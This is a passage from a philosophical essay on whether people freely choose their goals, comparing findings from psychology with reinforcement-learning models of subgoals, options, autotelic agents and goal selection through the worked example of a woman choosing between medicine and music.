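The measure gives odd results for Mara. With values of 81 and 70, it gives her about 0.0003 bits of freedom, which is almost none. Dividing all the rewards by ten changes none of her preferences, but the values become 8.1 and 7 and her freedom rises to about 0.81 bits. Rehn mentions that his formula depends on the scale of the values but sets the problem aside.

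He also discusses people who feel free while being sure what they want. A diner who has settled on meatballs feels free, even though he is annoyed when the waiter suggests herring. Rehn replies that little is at stake and that the diner remembers having had no preference when he sat down. This may be right about the diner, but it does not explain why people feel free when they pursue a goal they have had for years, or why important and evenly balanced choices feel unfree. The measure may suit talk about threats and bribes better than the experience of choosing how to live.

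If felt freedom depends mostly on good outcomes, a fixed objective need not weaken it. Mara might feel freer when medicine is clearly better for her than when the two careers are equally good. But she might then feel free mainly because she is getting something she wants, so the feeling is poor evidence that nothing had settled the choice. Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, define the freedom of a decision as a person's capacity to shape it consciously according to her own values and needs. Mara could have a great deal of this freedom even if her objective settled which career she would choose.

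People also seem to like having a choice. *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2022) measured how much reward people would give up to have one. Participants chose between a free option, which let them pick one of two abstract images, and a forced option, which made them take an image the computer had selected. The images paid money with probabilities that participants had learned during training.

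In the first experiment, the better free image paid exactly as often as the forced one, so the free option had no financial advantage. The 58 participants still took it in 64% of trials. In one set of trials, the forced image and one free image always paid, while the other free image never did. Having a choice could then only lead to mistakes, and people earned slightly less when they took the free option. They still took it about as often as in the other sets. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation for this preference, because they had very little left to find out.

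The second experiment, with 36 new participants, measured the strength of this preference. The better free image paid 75% of the time throughout. People took the free option in 68% of trials when the forced image also paid 75% of the time, in 49% when it paid 85% of the time, and in 39% when it paid 95% of the time. Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would on average be indifferent between the two options if the forced image paid 88% of the time. On that estimate, they would give up roughly one payment in every eight trials to choose for themselves.

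A fixed reward function can easily account for this. If choosing carries a reward equal to 0.13 of a payment, an agent that maximises reward will behave like the average participant. The result supports the idea that people value choosing, but it doesn't show whether anything in them had already determined what they would choose.

### How people come to choose life goals

In nearly all of these studies, people chose an action with small consequences, such as pressing a button. When Nahmias and colleagues had 12 people think aloud while choosing between three apartments, they mostly listed features they liked or disliked. Nobody mentioned a self that decided something otherwise left open. Choosing an apartment because it has a washing machine is very different from choosing a life in medicine, where Mara may also be deciding which features of a life matter to her.

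The psychologist Kennon Sheldon has studied personal goals more directly. As a graduate student, he noticed that researchers had studied how people plan and pursue goals but said little about how people choose them. In *Optimizing free will*, Sheldon (2025) recalls that when he later asked people why they pursued their goals, many described goals they neither wanted nor liked.

Sheldon calls a goal *self-concordant* if it fits a person's deeper interests and values. He measures this by asking whether the person pursues it out of interest and conviction or because of pressure and obligation. When experimenters randomly assigned people goals that did not suit their measured personalities, those goals scored lower on this measure. In Sheldon's model, people put more lasting effort into self-concordant goals and so are more likely to reach them. Reaching them also makes people happier, while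 reaching other goals has little or no effect.

This suggests that choosing a goal is different from caring about it. Mara could announce that she will be a doctor, study for years and still not care about medicine. It also raises a problem for the feeling that nothing in her settles the matter, because a goal can only fit her deeper interests if she already has some. Those interests might make music a better choice for her without determining that she will choose it.

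Sheldon's recent account of how people find such goals divides the choice into four stages. First, a person notices that she is dissatisfied. She then asks herself questions like "What do I really want?" If no answer comes, she stops deliberately thinking about them, and connections form outside her awareness. Finally, an answer comes as a sudden insight, such as "I want to be a teacher", and she can decide whether to make it her goal. Sheldon regards this as a compatibilist picture of free will, in which the unconscious mind produces possibilities and the conscious self selects from them.

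Two studies by Sheldon and his colleagues support parts of this account. In one, people recalled a time when they had worked out what they wanted to do in life, and in the other, researchers guided people through the process. People who did more conscious reflection at the start tended to have more unconscious activity later, which in turn was associated with a stronger insight. Those with stronger insights reported greater well-being and felt more like a unified person.

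But the studies rely on people's own reports, and someone who changed careers because of an insight has a reason to remember it as profound. A strong insight can also be wrong. The studies are more useful as evidence of what choosing a goal feels like. "I want to be a teacher" sounds like something a person has found out about herself, so at least some people may feel that part of the answer was already in them.

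### Why a learner with a fixed objective might feel free

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that it is false. Mara believes there is a piano in the room because light from the piano reaches her eyes, and this explanation gives her no reason to doubt it. An explanation counts against a belief when it shows that the person would have held it whether or not it was true. If a drug made Mara see pianos everywhere, seeing one would no longer give her a reason to believe it was there, although there might still be a piano in the room.

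A judgment can also be true even if the experience behind it is partly wrong. In *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, Horgan and Timmons (2022) compare freedom with colour. Perhaps nothing has redness exactly as we see it, but we often speak truly when we call a tomato red, because we are claiming less than the experience presents. Similarly, Mara might experience her choice as uncaused but claim less than that when she makes the ordinary statement that the choice was hers.

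#### Learning from what one did not do

Rehn's explanation of why people believe they have free will starts from a problem in learning. When a reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, a learner has to work out which actions mattered. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Many algorithms give more credit to more recent actions. An investor who learned this way might find at work that one of his assets had crashed overnight, and blame the tie he put on that morning.

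A better learner would ask whether the asset would have crashed if he had worn a different tie. To answer, he has to imagine a past in which he acted differently although nothing before the action had changed. He stipulates that he picks the other tie, so nothing in the imagined past causes him to pick it. Rehn argues that people imagine such pasts so often that they come to believe they can really act independently of causes.

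Rehn doesn't think planning has to produce this belief. If Mara imagines studying music next year, she may still do it, and imagining it may be part of what causes her to. She doesn't have to believe she could have done something she didn't do. Rehn contrasts his view with Oisín Deery's, which traced the belief in free will to people's experience of imagining possible futures.

Rehn considers the belief useful but mistaken, though the learning he describes doesn't require the mistaken part. An engineer can ask whether a bridge would have stood with a thicker beam without thinking the beam could have made itself thicker. Likewise, Mara can learn from the thought "If I had practised more, I would have passed the audition", which can be true even if determinism is true. People may go on to conclude that their actions have no causes, but Rehn's argument shows only why that conclusion would be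 tempting.

The experience of choosing goals also provides little evidence about whether people are free to choose their objective. Suppose Mara, after ten years as a doctor, wonders whether she should have been a musician. She has to imagine the other career, but to learn whether it would have been better for her, she has to judge both lives by the same standard. Learning by such comparisons could make her goals seem open without making her objective seem open.

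#### Deciding before one can predict

A different explanation comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, Mara cannot assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing between them. One argument for this uses bets. If she thought she was 90% likely to choose medicine, she should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. But she can make sure of winning by choosing medicine, so the amount she would pay does not measure how likely she thought that choice was.

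This shows that bets are a poor way to measure such a probability, but she may still have one. People do seem to predict their own choices. Mara might be fairly sure that she will end up in medicine and still spend another week thinking it over.

Tomis Kapitan's weaker claim is easier to defend. As Deery and colleagues explain, he argued in 1986 that a person who deliberates has to presume that her options are open, but only in the sense that nothing she knows or believes rules them out. Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen made the stronger claim that she must believe each option really is in her power.

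One would expect an agent that plans to have Kapitan's kind of openness. To predict her choice from the values of the two careers, Mara would first have to work out those values, and by then she would have mostly decided. Predicting too early could also leave her worse off. While she still expects only 8 a year from medicine, she might correctly predict that, on her present beliefs, she will choose music. If she therefore stopped considering medicine, she would never spend the summer in the hospital, and her life would be worth 70 instead of 81. An agent with a fixed objective thus has a good reason to keep treating its options as open.

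J. David Velleman, in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), describes a different feature of deciding. Suppose Mara's brother has good evidence that she will apply to medical school. If he says that she will apply to a music college instead, he will probably be wrong. But if Mara says "I'm going to apply to a music college" as her decision, she will apply and her statement will be true. The same goes for medical school, so she can say either without first looking for evidence about which she will do. Velleman argues that people mistake this freedom to say either thing for a future that causes have left open.

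On this view, Mara is right that she can make up her mind without first finding out what she will decide, and that her decision settles the matter. She is wrong only if she concludes that nobody could have predicted her decision.

Velleman's account works less well for the goals themselves. Deciding to apply to medical school is normally enough to make Mara apply, but deciding to become a doctor does not guarantee that she will pass the exams. Deciding to love music for its own sake may achieve even less. Some people in Sheldon's research adopted and pursued goals without coming to care about them. Velleman's account can explain why it seems up to Mara which goal she takes up, but claim 1 is that people sometimes choose what to pursue for its own sake, and that may take more than a decision.

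#### Not knowing the causes

Spinoza gave a simpler explanation in his *Ethics* (1677). He argued that people think they are free because they are aware of what they want but not of what makes them want it. In a letter, he imagined a stone that becomes conscious while flying through the air. Aware only of its effort to keep moving, it would believe it was moving freely because it wanted to.

The fixed-objective model fits this explanation well. Mara notices that music attracts her, but she may never be aware of the reward function that helped make it attractive. If she felt that nothing in her had settled the choice, that might be because she could not observe what had settled it.

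But not noticing a cause is different from noticing that there is none. Someone who hears nothing from the next room has not heard that the room is empty. According to Honma and Inarimori, Terry Horgan makes this distinction about choice and thinks people may confuse the two. If Mara simply does not experience any cause of her decision, her experience is not mistaken, but she would be mistaken to conclude that the decision had no cause.

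Ignorance of causes also cannot be the whole explanation. People rarely know what causes their hiccups, but they do not feel that they hiccup freely. If ignorance were enough, choices made for obscure reasons should feel freer than those made for clear ones, and the findings of Wells and Westcott suggest otherwise. Mara also differs from the stone, which would follow the same path whatever it wanted, because her thinking affects what she does. She can be right that she settles the matter even if she does not know where her standard came from.

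Spinoza's explanation casts more doubt on her feeling that nothing already in her settles the choice. She could have that feeling even if a fixed objective were working outside her awareness, so she cannot use it as evidence that she has no such objective. But the explanation is not evidence that she has one either. She could be just as ignorant of the causes of her wants if her objective had changed many times, or if she had never had one.

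## Treating chosen goals as means to the objective

The simplest way to reconcile the experience with the model changes little in either. Mara really does choose between medicine and music, and she may choose differently next year. Whichever she chooses is a *subgoal*, which she adopts because she expects it to serve her objective, and that objective stays the same when her subgoals change.

### Aristotle and Hume

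Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This still leaves a lot to decide. Someone whose end is to live well has to work out whether she would live better as a doctor or as a musician.

David Hume gave reason a smaller role. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called it the "slave of the passions", because we can use it to learn what is true and what leads to what, but it cannot make us want anything by itself. He later gave the example of a man who is asked why he exercises. The man will say that he wants to stay healthy, and if asked why, that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume thought he didn't need one, since something has to be desirable on its own account.

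Hume did think that reason could change our desires indirectly. We stop wanting something once we learn it doesn't exist, and we stop wanting to take a step once we learn it won't get us what we want. Mara's summer in the hospital changed her desires in a similar way. She corrected a belief about doctors' lives, and then she wanted to be a doctor.

### How an agent can set itself goals

Reinforcement learning turns this idea into a procedure. Its basic unit is the *option*, a way of behaving that can last for many steps. As researchers originally defined it in 1999, an option has three parts:

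- a set of states in which the agent may start it
- a policy for acting while it lasts
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that it ends in each state.

For Mara, training as a doctor could be an option. She can start it once she has a place at medical school. Her policy is to go to lectures, study and work on the wards, and the option stops when she qualifies or drops out.

Options allow an agent to plan in large steps. The agent learns to predict how much discounted reward it will collect during an option and where it will be when the option stops. It can then estimate the value of taking the option:

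reward during the option + γ^(number of steps) × value of the state where it stops

Mara's training takes two years, yields no reward along the way, and leaves her in a state worth 100. Its value is 0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81, as before, but she can now work this out without thinking about individual lectures.

Good options are hard to find among the enormous number of possible ones. A common method is to give the agent a smaller task, such as reaching a doorway, and keep the solution as an option. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of these smaller tasks ignored the original problem's reward. A student who pursued a place in medical school that way would take the quickest route even if it ruined her health.

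Sutton and colleagues propose *reward-respecting subtasks* instead. The agent tries to reach a state with some particular feature, but every reward and penalty on the way still counts. To estimate the value of a state, the agent multiplies each of its features by a weight and adds up the results. If the subtask is to attain feature i, the value of stopping in state s is

zⁱ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ⁱxᵢ(s)

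Here x(s) lists the features of the state, w lists their weights, and w·x(s) is the ordinary estimate of the state's value. The formula replaces feature i's weight in that estimate with a higher one, w̄ⁱ, called the *bonus weight*. The agent maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it collects and this stopping value. It stops when the stopping value is at least as high as the return it expects from continuing.

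Suppose Mara values being newly qualified at 100, of which 60 comes from having a medical degree and 40 from living near her family. If the bonus weight for the degree is 75, the stopping value is 100 − 60 + 75 = 115. This gives her an extra incentive of 15 to get the degree, but she still takes account of her family and anything she suffers during training.

Sutton and colleagues have the agent overrate its subgoals. They set the bonus weight to one of the highest values that the feature's weight reaches as the agent's estimates change, so the agent can learn how to attain the feature before it becomes especially valuable. A subgoal is useful partly because it differs a little from the objective it serves. If the agent used the ordinary estimate, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing.

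#### What the experiments found

Sutton and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent started in one room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a penalty area in the first room gave a reward of −1, and all other steps gave 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route went around the penalty area and had a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

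They compared two options for reaching the doorway. One took the shortest path, straight through the penalty area, and the other respected reward and went around it. The agent found a good plan much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single steps alone. It was slower with the shortest-path option than with single steps alone. The agent eventually found the best route in every case.

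The learned option also depended on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, it avoided the penalty area. With a weight of 100, it took the shortest path to the doorway despite the penalties, and with a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between. A subgoal can therefore outweigh the original rewards while the agent is pursuing it, even though the reward function has not changed. But the agent doesn't have to use such an option when it plans for its main task.

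In a second test, the world had four rooms, and each move went in the wrong direction a third of the time. Planning was faster with reward-respecting options than with three other kinds of option. Planning with single steps alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all four, although Sutton and colleagues warn that this difference may not be significant. The results therefore suggest that subgoals help find a good plan sooner, but not that they help find a better one. Finding a good plan sooner is still a considerable benefit to a person with limited time to choose a career.

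However, in both experiments, the researchers decided that doorways would make good subgoals. The agent only worked out how to reach them, so it had less choice over its goals than Mara seems to have.

#### Setting subgoals continuously

Richard Sutton's OaK proposal, short for "Options and Knowledge", would give this choice to the agent. According to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's talk on it at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, an OaK agent would build new features from its existing ones, rank them, and set itself a subproblem for each of the most highly ranked. It would learn to solve these subproblems, predict what the solutions lead to, and plan with those predictions. Meanwhile, it would track how useful everything had been and use that to decide what to keep.

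All of this would happen in parallel while the agent was operating. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out an earlier research programme, which includes OaK, in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. They say that if an agent constructs its own subtasks, it should be able to do so at every time step, and that reward defines the agent's ultimate goal. The agent would therefore keep inventing goals, including ones its designers had never thought of, but always for the sake of the same total reward.

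People's goals develop in a similar way. At six, Mara could not have aimed to play a late Beethoven quartet well, because she didn't know what that would involve. She could form that goal only after she had learned to hear things she once missed. But OaK is still mostly a plan. According to galtay, Sutton considered some of its steps done, while for others he had many ideas but no specific proposal.

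### Mara changes her mind

After her summer in the hospital, Mara values medicine at 81 and music at 70, so she plans to become a doctor. Before medical school starts, she spends a season playing in an orchestra and learns that a life in music would give her 9 a year, not 7. Music is now worth 9 × 10 = 90, more than medicine's 81.

| When | Expected yearly reward as a doctor | Expected yearly reward as a musician | Value of medicine | Value of music | Her goal |
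| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the hospital | 8 | 7 | 64.8 | 70 | Music |
| After the hospital | 10 | 7 | 81 | 70 | Medicine |
| After the orchestra | 10 | 9 | 81 | 90 | Music |

Mara has changed her goal twice, but her reward function and discount factor have stayed the same. Her reward function always assigned 9 to a year of music, and she had been wrong about that value.

Her best choice also depends on when she learns about music. If she learned about it after one year at medical school, she would be a year from qualifying, and medicine would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, the same as music. After two years medicine would be worth 100, and she should stay, even though she would have chosen music if she had known about it at the start. A fixed objective can therefore give her a reason to keep a goal that she would not choose if she were starting again, because she has already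 completed the unrewarding years.

On this account, most of Mara's experience of choosing is accurate, in that both careers are open, the decision is hers, and she can revise it. As before, the exception is her feeling that nothing already in her settles the choice. The account is also hard to reconcile with claim 1, that people sometimes choose what to pursue for its own sake, because Mara seems to choose music only as a means to the objective.

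### Science and love as instruments

De Font-Reaulx, among others, objects that if all the goals we choose are subgoals, then science and love are only means to the objective. A physicist who spends thirty years trying to understand turbulence would be doing it for the reward, and so would a father who looks after his daughter.

The problem with treating chosen goals as means is that we are happy to replace means with better ones. If I find a better coffee grinder, the trouble of switching is my only reason to keep the old one. If Mara found that a career in law was worth 91, she would give up music for it, and the model can't represent the idea that she had lost something irreplaceable. A father who would exchange his daughter for a slightly more rewarding child does not love her in the way most of us think fathers should.

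A defender can reply that playing music is rewarding in itself, so it is more like drinking the coffee than grinding the beans. But Mara could still exchange music for law, because if a year of music matters only for its reward of 9, anything with a higher reward is better. A full reply has to show how a goal can matter to her apart from its reward.

### Goals with a stored value

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people often select goals by habit, without calculating the reward from a goal each time they take it up, and then plan how to reach them. They give the example of a journalist who knows from experience that getting interviews is worthwhile. She doesn't have to work this out again every morning, but she does have to plan, because getting an interview with a president takes different steps from getting one with a dissident.

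To test this, they had people choose repeatedly between two actions drawn from a set of four. Some actions usually led to a blue state and others to a red one, so a person's choice showed which colour she was aiming for. Every action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead, in which case she received whatever reward followed it.

Suppose someone chooses action 1 to reach blue but lands on green and gets a good reward. A perfect planner would not conclude that blue is a better goal, because any other action was just as likely to lead to green. A person with a simple habit would become more likely to repeat action 1. Across several experiments, Cushman and Morris found that people also became more likely to choose action 3, a different action that usually led to blue. The reward seems to have increased the value they stored for the goal of reaching blue, not just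 for the action they had taken.

If Mara stores values like this, she can sit down to practise without thinking about reward at all. She can also keep choosing to practise for a while after it stops being rewarding. Suppose practising has a stored value of 8 and watching a film has one of 5. If practising stops being rewarding and she lowers its value by a tenth after each session, she will choose it five more times before its value falls below the film's, to about 4.7.

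This shows that a chosen goal need not feel like a means, and that a person can pursue it without calculating. But it falls well short of showing that people value such goals for their own sake. Someone who keeps checking her phone long after the interesting messages have stopped may also be acting on a stored value, and we wouldn't say that she loves checking it. The stored value is still an estimate of reward, and it fades as she learns that the reward has gone.

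### Choosing an end in order to have something to live for

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, answers more directly by rejecting claim 4. He argues that a person can choose an end as a means to something else and then pursue it for its own sake.

Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She settles on becoming a surgeon. He calls her goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. The most general maieutic end is to find something to live for. Kate chose surgery because it would give her a career, but it doesn't follow that she operates on people in order to have a career. She may do it for its own sake.

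Schmidtz argues that Kate need not pursue surgery for the same reason she chose it. The claim that she must is about human psychology, not logic, and he finds it not very plausible. He may have cultivated his own love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but if that had remained his only reason to write, he would have no chance of still wanting to write after he retired.

Schmidtz also points out that Kate stops pursuing the goal of settling on a career once she has settled on one. She may still value having a career, but valuing something is different from pursuing it. He always values his car, for example, but he doesn't normally pursue it.

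This reply does not fully apply to Mara, because she never finishes serving her objective. Schmidtz considers a similar problem for his own view. Kate may keep looking for things to live for throughout her life, so perhaps she pursues everything as a means to that. Schmidtz responds with the case of Kate's husband, whom she chose partly because she wanted someone to devote herself to. If her husband dies, her devotion no longer gives her someone to live for. If her devotion were only a means to that, she should drop it and look for someone else. But she can't, because she has become devoted to him in particular.

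This answers the worry about replacement, since Kate does not treat her husband as one of many people who could have served the same purpose. Schmidtz also explains why someone would let herself become so attached. Kate's career and marriage give her so much to live for partly because she has stopped thinking about how much they give her.

The same reasoning can apply to an agent with a fixed objective. Suppose music yields 9 a year if Mara plays for love of it, but only 6 if she is always asking what she gets out of it. Music is then worth 90 if she plays wholeheartedly and 60 if she keeps calculating, while medicine is worth 81. She should choose medicine if she can't stop calculating. But if she can learn to play wholeheartedly, she best serves her objective by choosing music and not consulting that objective every day.

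But according to claim 2, a learning agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its objective best, and Mara makes choices every day, not only when she picks a career. If she practises on Tuesday because she loves music, claim 2 does not explain why she practises that day, even if it explains why she became a musician. She aimed at the objective when she chose her career. Since then, it has been more like a training criterion, in that it shaped what she wants but she does not aim at it. Someone who insists that people aim at their objective in every choice cannot accept this reply.

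Schmidtz would not leave the objective fixed. He compares the ends we start with, such as survival, to launching pads that we can leave behind. In his most ambitious model, survival gives us a reason to find things to live for, and those things give us a reason to survive, so no end is simply given. A fixed-objective model cannot include this, because it takes its objective as given, but it can still use his distinction between choosing and pursuing. It also fits well with a point he takes from Harry Frankfurt, that a person can only ask what to care about if she already cares about some things.

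In one of Schmidtz's harder cases, a chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied with his life partly because chess has left him unable to find anything else important. Schmidtz thinks we can still question the grandmaster's choice if he could have had more to live for. A fixed objective would provide a standard for doing so, because someone could be wholehearted about a goal and still have chosen badly by that standard.

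Schmidtz offers his models as a possibility, not as an account of how everyone acquires ends. That is enough to cast doubt on claim 4, because one believable exception would refute the claim that what is chosen because it serves a fixed objective is *only* a means to it.

### Making a vague end specific

Other philosophers reject Aristotle's starting point, or at least the usual reading of it. Aurel Kolnai stated his disagreement in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that we often begin with only a vague description of what we want, such as a satisfying profession, and that the difficulty is deciding what would count as one, not finding a way to get it. Richardson (1994) developed a full theory of how people can reason about their final ends.

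On this view, medicine would be part of Mara's satisfying life, not a means to it in the way that grinding beans is a means to coffee. Schmidtz calls such an end *constitutive*. If he wants some exercise and goes for a two-mile run, the run is the exercise rather than a step that leads to it.

This makes "mere instrument" a poor description of many chosen goals, but it is less clear that Mara has chosen a final end. Schmidtz doubts that we deliberate about an end whenever we deliberate about what it consists of. For example, a man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. Defenders of specification can reply that a satisfying life is much less definite than a suit. Before Mara decides what would satisfy her, she has very little to aim at, so her decision does much more than fill in a detail.

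The reply accurately describes the experience of choosing, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed objective. In the model, Mara's reward function already assigns a number to each year of medicine and each year of music, so it is not vague. If the vague end is the objective, she changes the objective when she makes it more specific, and claim 3 is false. If the vague end is only her rough idea of what the objective rewards, she can be wrong about what fits the objective, and making her idea more specific seems more like finding something out than deciding. She could still make the end more specific by choosing between two lives that score exactly the same.

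### When a goal outlasts its use

Suppose Mara becomes a musician and is glad she did for fifteen years. Then she injures her hand. She can still play, but from now on music will yield only 4 a year and be worth 40. She could still retrain as a doctor, which would be worth 81. She knows all this with certainty and keeps playing.

If goals are subgoals, she should stop, as the artificial agents would. In the two-room experiment, the agent had learned to head for the doorway, but when it was already close to the final goal, it went straight there instead of turning back. An OaK agent would track how useful its subproblems were to decide which to keep. Neither agent has any reason to keep a subgoal once it can see that another would bring more reward.

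A stored value can't explain why Mara keeps playing. It might keep her at the piano for some weeks after the injury, but she knows the old estimate is wrong and doesn't rely on it when she compares the two lives. Wholeheartedness might explain why she was slow to make the comparison. She may also have good reasons not to reopen a settled question every time something goes wrong. But she has reopened this one and judged medicine to be the better choice.

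A defender could say that loyalty to music yields another 5 a year, which would bring its value back to 90. This might be true, and it would be a serious explanation if the reward for loyalty also predicted what she did in her friendships or how she reacted to earlier setbacks. If the only evidence is that she kept playing, the defender has rewritten the reward function to fit her choice.

He could also say that she is making a mistake. People do waste years on goals that no longer do them any good, and some later agree that they were wrong. But Mara might not agree, even after careful thought. Kate's devotion to her dead husband raises the same difficulty. It was the best evidence that a chosen end can become a final one, because it continued after it had stopped giving her someone to live for. The more clearly a person's goal is final in this sense, the less we can explain why she still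 has it by saying that it serves her objective.

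## Letting the agent select its own reward function

Mara knows that medicine would now bring her more reward, yet she keeps playing the piano with an injured hand. Perhaps taking up music changed what she finds rewarding. Several researchers think that adopting a goal can have this effect. They deny claim 3, that people are learning agents with a fixed objective, and this removes the contradiction. But they then have to explain how a person selects a goal, which is hard to do without bringing in another objective.

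### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield reverse the usual model, in which an agent has goals because reaching them brings reward. A video game scores a player's actions, but an animal in nature receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out for itself what they are worth. People do this partly with cognitive set points, which make it rewarding to get closer to a goal they have acquired. For example, a high-school student choosing a career would have to search an impossibly large number of futures to maximise reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she first selects a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then does whatever brings her closer to it.

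In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) define reward in general as a signal of how well an agent is doing relative to its current goal. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for a friend and the other racing. Finding the friend rewards only the first skier.

Suppose Mara is 10 units short of being a professional musician and 10 short of being a doctor, and a year of music practice would leave her 8 units short of the first and no closer to the second. The reward for that year is 10 − 8 = 2 if her goal is music and 0 if her goal is medicine. Until she has a goal, the reward is undefined, so she cannot choose between the careers by adding up their rewards. Once she has chosen music, though, she can pursue it for its own sake, because her reward consists of progress in music.

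People's rewards seem to depend on their goals. Molinaro and Collins report that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had aimed for. They also report that people can value an unfamiliar, neutral outcome as soon as it fits a current goal, and then learn from it as they would from a reward. An unfamiliar outcome has had no time to become associated with food or praise.

However, a defender of claim 3 can treat the goal as part of the state, as with thirst. One fixed rule could then give a reward of 2 for a year's practice when Mara wants to be a musician and 0 when she wants to be a doctor. Refuting claim 3 therefore requires showing that the goals themselves change in a way that no fixed objective governs, not just that goals affect reward.

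### Artificial agents that invent goals

Some engineers have built agents that set their own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys these agents and calls them *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". The agent's task is a Markov decision process with no reward function to maximise, so the agent supplies its own. Each goal has a compact description, such as a target position or a sentence, and an achievement function, which scores the agent's progress.

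In each cycle, such an agent observes its situation, selects a goal and follows its current policy for that goal. It then scores what happened with the achievement function and uses the scores as rewards to improve the policy. It can also score the same events against goals it was not pursuing. If Mara set out to play a piece from memory, got lost and improvised an ending, she would have failed at her original goal but learned something about improvising. The more advanced agents also revise which goals they recognise, how they score them and how they select among them.

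In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues describe, engineers define the possible goals in advance, such as all the positions in a maze, and often score progress by distance to the goal. A few systems learn for themselves how to score progress. One of these, IMAGINE, makes up new goals by recombining the descriptions of goals it has already met, so it can aim at things it has never experienced.

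An agent that picked goals at random would waste a lot of time, since some goals are trivial and others impossible. A common remedy is to favour goals with high *learning progress*, where the agent's performance is changing. Suppose over the past month Mara's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on a sonata and from 98% to 99% on scales, and stayed at zero on a concerto. Her learning progress is 0.30 on the sonata, 0.01 on the scales and 0 on the concerto, so she practises the sonata.

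Some of these agents score a fall in performance the same way as a rise, so they return to skills they are losing. This could explain why Mara keeps playing after her injury. If her success rate on the sonata fell from 90% to 40%, the sonata would score 0.50, and she would go back to it. But she would lose interest once her playing settled at its new level, whereas a person who loves music may play for decades without improving much.

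According to Colas and colleagues, learning progress is a proxy for long-term improvement in the agent's performance, which is usually hard to optimise directly. So even when these agents invent their own goals, they select them by a standard their designers chose.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman proposes that an agent can derive its objectives from its own internal state. His model has two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal g, which is a particular state, and its reward function is

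R_g(s) = 1 if s is the goal state g, and 0 otherwise

The value of pursuing the goal, V, is the expected discounted sum of these rewards, as in an ordinary task. At the higher level, the agent acts by choosing a goal, and choosing music gives it a different reward function than choosing medicine would. This higher level is also a Markov decision process. Gershman calls its value function a *subjective function* because it depends on features of the agent, such as what the agent has learned so far.

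Many functions could play this role, so he lists five criteria for a good one:

- The agent should come to pursue many different goals, and should not go round in circles between a few.
- It should widen its range efficiently, by picking achievable goals and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should be able to compute the function with the machinery it already uses to pursue goals.
- It should not be able to cheat by making everything rewarding.
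- The function should not depend on awkward decisions about what belongs to the state, such as whether hunger does.

An agent that selected goals by value alone would fail the first test, because it would pick the nearest achievable goal over and over again. Gershman suggests that the agent select goals by *expected prediction error* instead. A prediction error is the amount by which things turn out better than the agent estimated. In temporal-difference learning, it is

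δ = reward now + γ × estimate for the next state − estimate for this state

The expected prediction error, U, is the expected discounted sum of these errors:

U = expected value of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Most of the terms cancel. Suppose a goal is two steps away and pays 1 on arrival, after which the episode ends. Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the agent's estimates for the three states on the way, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The errors are

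δ₀ = 0.9v₁ − v₀

δ₁ = 0.9v₂ − v₁

δ₂ = 1 − v₂

When we multiply these by 1, 0.9 and 0.81 and add them up, the terms in v₁ and v₂ cancel out. What remains is 0.81 − v₀, the true value of the goal minus the agent's first estimate of it. In general,

U = V − current estimate of V

as long as the estimates stay the same, or nearly so, while the errors add up.

Now suppose Mara gets a reward of 1 when she reaches her goal, and the episode then ends. Medicine is ten steps away and music is five. She has a fairly accurate idea of medicine but badly underrates her chances in music.

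| Goal | Steps away | True value V | Her estimate | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 10 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| Music | 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.20 | 0.390 |
| A goal she has mastered | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

Mara picks music, because it will go much better than she expects. An agent that selected by value would repeat the mastered goal.

If Mara had only the two careers to choose from, selecting by value would also lead her to music, but she might not stay there if she selected by surprise. As she learns what music is worth, her estimate rises to 0.590 and U falls to 0. Medicine, at 0.019, is now the better choice, although its value is still lower. Gershman also considers a mixture of the two quantities, for agents that still prefer higher values when they have nothing left to learn:

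αV + (1 − α)U

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. With these numbers, Mara stays with music if α is above about 0.07 and otherwise switches to medicine.

It is unclear how she could use this measure, because she cannot find U by subtraction. If she knew that music was worth 0.590, she would correct her estimate and U would vanish. She would have to learn separately which kinds of goal tend to turn out better than she expects, as someone might know that she always underrates parties. Gershman says that the higher level has to anticipate pleasant surprises, but he acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

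The measure does make cheating difficult. If Mara made every state perfectly rewarding, she would soon expect perfection everywhere, and nothing would surprise her.

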